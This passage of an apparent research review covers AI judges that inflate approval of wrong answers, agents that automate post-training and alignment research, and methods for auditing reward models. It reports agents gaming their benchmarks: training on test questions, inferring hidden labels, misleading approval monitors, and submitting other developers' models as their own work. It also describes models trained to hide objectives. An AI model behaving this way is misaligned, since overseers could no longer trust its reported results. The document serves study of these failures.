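|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
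| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, its wrong answers became more convincing to every other judge. The panel still accepted 55% of these wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs.

If the three panel members made independent errors, they would all accept $0.651 \times 0.480 \times 0.764 = 24\%$ of wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The panel actually accepted 44% and 55%. Shared errors thus accounted for much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even a panel with independent errors would have accepted nearly half of them.

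When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy did not become more accurate.

Zhou gives a general reason for this. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the panel will also accept plausible wrong answers more often than implausible ones. This holds for a majority vote, a unanimity rule or any other rule in which extra approvals can only help. Adding a judge solves the problem only if that judge rejects such answers for some reason other than how plausible they look.

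A panel of judges, like an average of reward models, adds less the more strongly its members' errors correlate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, which made its nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Both studies used fixed sets of responses. In a training loop, training also pushes the policy toward answers that the judges wrongly accept.

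### A judge that answers first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a test on 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

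A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed $1 - s$, where $s$ is its accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems when it worked alone, which puts the limit at about 7%. When the judge was only told to recompute, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced it, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

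The same idea works as a training reward. Zhou hid the policy's answer completely from the judge, had the judge solve the problem, and rewarded the policy when the two answers agreed. Across three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

These results depend on the judge being much more capable than the policy. The policy was right about a fifth of the time because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning, whereas the judge could solve nearly all the problems. In an ordinary closed loop, the same model answers and judges with the same reasoning, so it will tend to misjudge the problems it answers wrongly. If it repeats its wrong answer half the time, a judge that solves each problem before judging will accept half of the wrong answers. A model with 90% accuracy overall could have an $s$ close to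 zero, because the remaining 10% may be the problems it cannot solve.

In an experiment with programming problems, a weak judge approved many incorrect programs. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the 1.7B model was also the judge, its approval rate for the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 0.588. Having it write its own solution before judging increased the gap to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, writing a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

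The method also needs answers that software can compare. A school mathematics problem has one correct number and many wrong ones, so two independent solvers rarely make the same mistake, and their agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct. This does not work for essays, because the judge's essay would differ from the policy's even if both were excellent, so a mismatch would reveal nothing about quality. Having the judge commit to a preference between two responses would not work either, because there are only two possible verdicts, and two judges that both overvalue length will often agree on the worse response. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or executable tests, but leaves this to future work.

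### How far the result extends

All of Zhou's policies were small (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), and most of the training experiments used school mathematics. The effect also varied between models. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the approval rate inflated in three of five runs. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a stricter judge and initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

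The suppressed reasoning matters most. When Zhou let the Qwen3 models reason normally, their accuracy before training was 76–88% and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions built around common misconceptions, the model started at 89% accuracy, which the judge slightly underestimated. Someone who trains a capable model on problems it can mostly solve would see little of the failure in the headline result.

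A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In one run with normal reasoning and an accuracy of 83.6%, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small because only 16.4% of the answers were wrong ($0.164 \times 0.54 \approx 0.09$). If the judge accepted wrong answers at the same rate on problems that the model solves 30% of the time, the gap would be about 0.38.

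The programming experiment shows that low accuracy exposes the weakness even when reasoning isn't suppressed. Qwen3 1.7B reasoned normally and solved about 30% of the problems. Before any optimisation, its approval rate as a judge exceeded its accuracy by 0.275. Selecting its highest-rated program from 16 raised the gap to 0.588, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Developers who want to extend a model's abilities have to train it on problems it often fails, and Zhou's formula allows the largest gap on those problems.

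### Preferences without a correct answer

False positives and accuracy are defined only when each response is right or wrong. For advice or a short story, the closest substitute for correctness is approval by the people whose preferences the developers want to satisfy. The formula still holds if $a$ is the share of responses that those people would approve. But software cannot compute that share by matching answers, so the gap can grow without anyone measuring it.

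Training on open-ended tasks can produce such a gap. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The researchers had a language model read samples of the responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. A judge applied these penalties to every response. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better final results. This method automates some of the reading that engineers would otherwise do, but it can remove only habits that the language model recognises as bad.

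Rubrics offer similar protection. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them, and found that rubrics made every model more robust. Researchers already knew about all three biases, so the test does not show whether rubrics help against a new one.

The most encouraging result comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), in which a model improved its creative writing over more than 1,000 steps of rubric-based training without new data, human labels or a stronger judge. Human evaluators preferred the trained model in 70.5% of comparisons. Closed-loop training can therefore improve open-ended work as judged by people outside the loop. But without this independent check, the only evidence of improvement would have been automated scores.

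Another approach is to convert quality into something software can check. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does this with a game in which players write summaries or stories and then vote on who has a hidden identity. The software has the correct answer, so it can score the votes exactly. The resulting model beat its baselines in a human evaluation of creative writing. However, these scores are useful only if the clues that give the player away are related to quality. If players could identify one another by a stylistic quirk, training would reward the quirk or its absence.

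Many responses mix checkable and uncheckable parts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a software environment would respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to raise an AI judge's score by praising its own predictions. To counter this, the paper based part of the reward on fixed rules that the judge could not influence, and gave no credit for self-praise where the output had a definite correct value. A developer could similarly split the reward for a medical answer by checking the dose against a reference and having a judge score the tone.

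It is less clear whether checking one part would keep the judge reliable on the rest. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, known answers to 1% of the problems preserved accuracy on the other 99%, but every problem tested the same skill. Training a policy to state doses correctly would not obviously stop it from flattering the patient.

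## AI agents in place of post-training engineers

People designed all the training loops described so far. Even in self-rewarding training, researchers chose the algorithm, the scoring criteria and the number of rounds. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, write code and search the web for hours at a time, can now do much of this work. Three experiments published in 2026 tested how well agents do it, though people still set the agents' goals in all three.

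### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model that had only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. The agents received no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and could use any training method. Pairing each of four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The researchers compared the agents' models with the official versions, which the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

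In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples, which took too long. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and used its remaining time on a run with 30,000. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

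In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models. The base models averaged 7.5%, but this understates their ability, because they often answered in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they averaged 18.1% without further training.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
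|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

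The average weights each benchmark by 1 divided by the gap between the official and base models' scores. Function calling (turning a request into a correct software command) has the largest gap, so it gets only about 7% of the weight. It still accounts for the agent's entire lead over the base models with examples in their prompts. On the other six benchmarks combined, the agent's models scored slightly lower than those base models.

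Function calling also produced the agents' clearest win over human engineers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to score 89%, while Google's official version scored 67%. But Google was building a general-purpose model, and the agent had to teach only one skill. The same agent also often trained on this benchmark's test questions, which the benchmark's public dataset labels as training data. An AI judge checked every run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score, so the 89% is valid only if the judge didn't miss a violation in that run.

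The rules barred agents from training on test data, changing the evaluation software or submitting a different model. In an extended audit, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents. Some loaded test questions directly or copied them into data they described as synthetic. Others wrote training data aimed at specific test failures, or used public datasets containing questions derived from the test. One submitted an official model as its own work. Another acknowledged a ban on generating data with a paid service, then broke it several hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in its context.

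Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well, at 21.6%, with no flags, so the pattern may depend more on the particular model than on capability.

The agents hardly used preference training. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Some Claude agents added reinforcement learning with GRPO, but the reward was a simple check for the correct answer. Only one agent tried DPO, and only once, and none trained a reward model. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can build a learned reward and notice its faults. On creative writing, the task closest to ordinary preference training, the best agent's models scored 7.8%, compared with 70.2% for the official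 models.

These scores will soon be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. Rank and colleagues also plan to replace benchmarks and base models as agents improve, so scores on later versions may not be comparable with those from March 2026.

### Learning preferences from a weaker model

The second experiment came closer to reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, the models predicted which of two chat responses was better, as a reward model does. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model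 with 4 billion.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 75% accuracy has a PGR of 0.75.

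Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues call these agents automated alignment researchers because they proposed methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results themselves. Each agent worked in a separate computing environment, shared its findings with the others, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

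One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the chance that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.61$$

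and the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.21 and B stands. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help to correct them again.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The probabilities the model gave in the production comparisons were too close to even to correct many labels. If the strong model gives A and B a 50% chance each, the formula relies entirely on the teacher, so the method keeps every label from a teacher that does better than chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the probabilities poorly, because they had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. They report only one transfer attempt, and it did not use the method that had reached 0.97.

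The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions without limit and chose among methods by their test-set scores. Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and trained the next one from it. Others worked out individual test labels from changes in the returned score, found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, or ran the programs they were supposed to assess using the teacher's labels. The researchers had not predicted these forms of cheating, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

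The best method also worked on separate datasets in mathematics and coding. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding, where the strong model's initial predictions were much weaker. However, good results on a new test set don't rule out a shortcut. In both fields, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, presumably because the same patterns appeared there. The mathematics questions came from a different source, while the coding questions were harder problems from the same source. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

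### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents a job closer to that of an alignment engineer. The agents had to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once AI monitors had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model.

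The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which favours methods that work on all of them. Shares of 64%, 64% and 8% have a geometric mean of 32%, but an ordinary average of 45%. If a method brings no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

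The agents improved on all ten failures. Their best method closed 82% of the gap on deception but only 26% on sycophancy. For every failure, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation.

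Unlike the agents in PostTrainBench, these agents often used preference training. It was the main method in 28% of their proposals and 95% of those on power seeking. In one method for reducing sycophancy, the model answers a question, and a scripted user objects. The same model then writes two replies, one under an instruction to hold its position and one under an instruction to give way. DPO trains it to prefer the reply that holds its position. The instructions determine which reply is labeled as preferred, so neither a person nor an AI judge compares the two. If the model's first answer was wrong and the user was right, this rule would train the model to defend its mistake.

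Choosing the training objective mattered more than choosing the data, at least for sycophancy. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, while those with a free choice closed 26.4%. Adding a KL term to supervised fine-tuning brought the figure to 18.7%. The agents' design decisions therefore affected the outcome, as an engineer's would.

#### The comparison with human researchers

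For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

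However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. With that many attempts, some of the agents' lead comes from luck. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. An engineer who could see the results might have fixed this. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

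The two Anthropic studies differ on whether agents benefit from human direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster and finished higher when each started from a different, loosely described research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found similar results in 30 searches that started from a researcher's specific idea and 30 that did not. Giving five agents five different ideas didn't help either. They searched more widely at first than teams that shared one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run they had largely settled on one approach. Loose directions may leave agents more room to adapt than finished proposals do, and the newer model may also need less help. All the agents in the later study read the published literature first, so none of them worked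 without human ideas.

#### Cheating and monitoring

AI monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported.

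The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, and it also confirmed the later flags, so the count would miss any trick that this model doesn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

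#### A test on Claude

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a slightly stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% for alignment on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, scored 72%.

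This is the closest any of the three experiments came to automating the alignment of a production model, but the comparison favours the agent. The agent selected its dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's full training had to cover much more than these ten failures. The checkpoint had also received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data. People had fixed the training method in advance, and the agent could create only training data. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole, and they did not test whether the gains in their study would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

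### Benchmarks as the reward signal

Benchmark scores served as the reward signal for the agents in these experiments, which had no reward model. Each agent kept whatever raised its score, so any gap between the score and the quality it was meant to measure could affect the final method. People controlled the score in all three experiments, although AI did much of the checking for rule-breaking.

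| Experiment | Who set the target and the rules | Who enforced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | The researchers chose seven benchmarks and made an easier version of the one on health advice | An AI judge, which audited each run |
| Wen and colleagues | The researchers chose the problem and the metric, built the datasets and removed patterns that gave away the labels | The researchers, who kept the labels out of the agents' reach and patched the environment |
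| Chen and colleagues | The researchers chose the failures, the benchmarks and the limits on side effects | AI monitors, before training and after each run |

Chen and colleagues put the most work into checking the benchmarks used as targets. Before they accepted a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that a bad response reflected the behaviour in question, not a misunderstanding of the test. They also required each benchmark to differ from others that tested for the same failure.

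Their results depended heavily on this choice. When they gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is processing), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and worsened performance on the other. They repeated the test for disguised harmful requests with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. A developer who checked only the target benchmark could have mistaken these gains for a general improvement in safety.

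Even with more benchmarks, a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten safety measures at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. An agent with the same audit but no limit on refusals would have chosen a much less helpful model and reported more than twice the gain.

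The best methods also tended to finish close to the limits people had set. The winning 32-billion-parameter model was right at the threshold for refusals. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested general ability in mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, so the two intervals overlap unless the score drops by more than 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lost points on this test, and five lost between 9.5 and 12.

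All ten passed, but the rule was lenient. Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. With intervals this wide, a drop of about 8 or 9 points would be significant under the usual test, which would probably have rejected those five methods. Chen and colleagues report the losses and say that their rule can detect a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged. An automated pipeline that recorded only "pass" would have hidden these losses.

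There may also be diminishing returns, like those on the over-optimisation curve. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from four points in the deception ranking, with lower scores being safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Scores for prompt injection levelled off similarly, from 7.8 near the bottom to 2.5 in the middle and 2.1 for the winner. Moving from the middle of each ranking to the top raised the benchmark scores but hardly changed behaviour in the audit. However, the audit covered only four methods for each of the two failures, and the levelling off could also mean that small models trained for 30 minutes cannot get much safer.

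### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A benchmark can guide an agent only where somebody knows how to measure success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research doesn't meet this condition. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Fuzzy tasks lack the clear, expert-agreed criteria that crisp tasks have.

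A fuzzy task, one that people can't write down a rule for judging, is dangerous when it is also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can easily tell. An agent trained on systematically wrong judgements will learn to produce work that looks right to its reviewers, and the errors that remain will be those that reviewers tend to miss. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

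Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's research errors may be harder to find than a person's. The errors may not resemble human mistakes, so reviewers wouldn't know where to look. Agents also produce far more work than people have time to read, and their arguments may eventually become too complex for people to follow. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Later experiments expose errors in most sciences, but an alignment developer might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

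Combining papers that rely on the same assumption can lead to overconfidence, even when each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the odds start even and each paper triples the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the final odds are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless as evidence. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 5%. Reading each paper more carefully would not reveal this, because the mistake is in treating the papers as independent.

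Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of work largely avoids the danger, because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), makes the stronger claim that the deciding factor is "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

The reply is right about part of the work, because once people have fixed a benchmark and kept its answers secret, an agent can't raise its score with a persuasive but worthless paper. But people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues count that judgement among the most important fuzzy tasks in alignment. Chen and colleagues made such judgements whenever they accepted a benchmark or decided how large a loss of ability to allow. Some of their benchmarks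 also use a language model as the scorer, which introduces the biases of AI judges. The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better than the blog's.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that existing benchmarks or audits can measure, and accept that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to do well on crisp tasks while people choose the targets and interpret the results. It remains uncertain how much of alignment can be measured in this way, and whether the measurable part includes the failures that matter most.

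Agents appear less capable on research tasks without a fixed score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that when AI agents wrote papers on questions taken from other researchers' projects, those researchers rejected the papers. The experts could recognise inadequate work in this case, but Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about work that experts would approve by mistake. This kind of test can't measure how often that happens.

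They see two main ways to train agents for these tasks. One is to train them on related problems that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But confirming that it has would require some way to judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which divides a hard judgement into parts that people can assess more easily. Some of those parts will still be fuzzy, and current methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

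The difficulty would grow if agents also designed the benchmarks. People invented the measure that Wen and colleagues' agents optimised and could examine it before the agents began. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A flaw in one of these measures would affect every method that later agents used the measure to select, and people could not detect the flaw from the scores alone.

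## Auditing a learned reward

A reward model can pass its flaws on to everything that depends on it, so developers have good reason to audit it before training starts. Most audits use responses collected in advance, which limits what they can establish.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The standard audit runs the reward model on labelled preference pairs held out of its training data and counts how often the preferred response scores higher. The result is a single percentage, which leaderboards such as RewardBench use to rank reward models.

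A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. They also cite evidence from RewardBench 2's developers that good scores may not carry over to training when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages.

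Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards, and it can't show whether responses were preferred for their quality or their length.

### Controlled changes to a response

An auditor can learn more by changing one thing about a pair and scoring it again. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this into a statistical test. It takes a set of labelled pairs and a rule for altering them, such as adding typing errors to the prompt or presenting the responses in another format. The test measures the reward model's confidence in each pair, which is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, before and after the change. If $\Delta$ is the loss of confidence on a pair, the effect size is

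$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}$$

The software tests whether chance could explain the loss by randomly flipping the signs of the differences many times and comparing the results with the real one. The reward model fails if chance is an unlikely explanation and $\hat e$ exceeds a margin $m$.

Confidence is more sensitive than accuracy. If a change lowers confidence in the preferred response from 0.90 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same because that response still wins. Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of change and correct for the false alarms that come from running many tests. They report that the weaknesses they measured affect the models that developers later train.

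Zang and colleagues give no universal default for the margin $m$, so the user has to choose it. Suppose confidence falls by 0.02 on average over 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The drop is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly real. Its effect size is 0.1, so the reward model passes if $m$ is 0.2 and fails if $m$ is 0.05. The right margin depends on what the model is for, which statistics can't determine.

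The audit also covers only the changes on its list and detects only losses of confidence. The old DeBERTa reward model would probably have passed, because its bias towards length made it more accurate when Fein and colleagues padded the correct solutions.

### Explanations learned from edits

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features that a reward model scores highly, instead of starting from a list of them. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, is told which response scored higher, and writes short explanations such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

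GPT-4o wrote the first set of explanations, and the researchers fine-tuned explainers of 4 to 12 billion parameters on them. Each explainer then proposed several explanations for new response pairs, and another model tested every proposal with two edits. One edit added the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward. The other removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. The researchers then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

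For one pair of responses to "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the reward model favours a direct answer at the start. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. But that response had also claimed that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, so the edit may have raised the reward partly by making the answer clearer about the facts. The second edit is stronger evidence because it kept the facts and only moved the direct answer to the end of the good response, which lowered the reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

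Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The training helped, but most explanations still failed at least one edit, so an auditor should run the edits before believing an explanation.

The researchers then used the explainer to look for faults in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs, they extracted six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise uncertainty ranges. Such ranges could be useful to the reader if the evidence supports them, but invented ones only look rigorous. GPT-5.5 filtered the preferences to decide which counted as potential faults.

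To correct the faults, the researchers had GPT-4o insert the suspicious behaviours into rejected responses, then fine-tuned the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations mattered more on a second benchmark of judging biases, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

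An explainer can describe only the differences that appear in the sample, so it will miss a preference for a kind of response that the sample doesn't contain. Policy optimisation tends to produce responses of that kind.

### Features inside the reward model

An auditor with access to the reward model's parameters can look for its preferences in its internal activations. The verbosity direction that Fein and colleagues removed is a simple example, but they had to suspect verbosity before they could look for it. With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular preference in advance. This second network learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few features in a very large dictionary. The auditor reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, names the feature, and checks whether it raises or lowers the reward. Two recent projects cited by He and colleagues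 applied sparse autoencoders to reward models, one with a focus on safety.

The output is a list of named features, and the names are guesses. A feature that seems to represent politeness may also respond to something missing from the auditor's examples. Features can also fail to separate what matters. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove deference to users, they also suppressed agreement with correct statements.

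### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's faults, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit found. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it, so their findings can be checked against a known answer.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which they taught a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to conceal them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. In another game, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tests, and they classified one of the five correctly.

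Kocher and colleagues developed an automatic first step for such searches. Their method, Diff Mining, runs a model and the version from before fine-tuning on the same ordinary web text. At each position, it records the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then lists the tokens that appear in these records most often. The recommended settings use 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each. A model that is unusually likely to mention chocolate after fine-tuning gives the word a slightly higher score even in unrelated text, where the model would almost never write it.

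For an open copy of the model with 52 beliefs, the list contained words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Different texts exposed different beliefs. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish responses, and school mathematics problems exposed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

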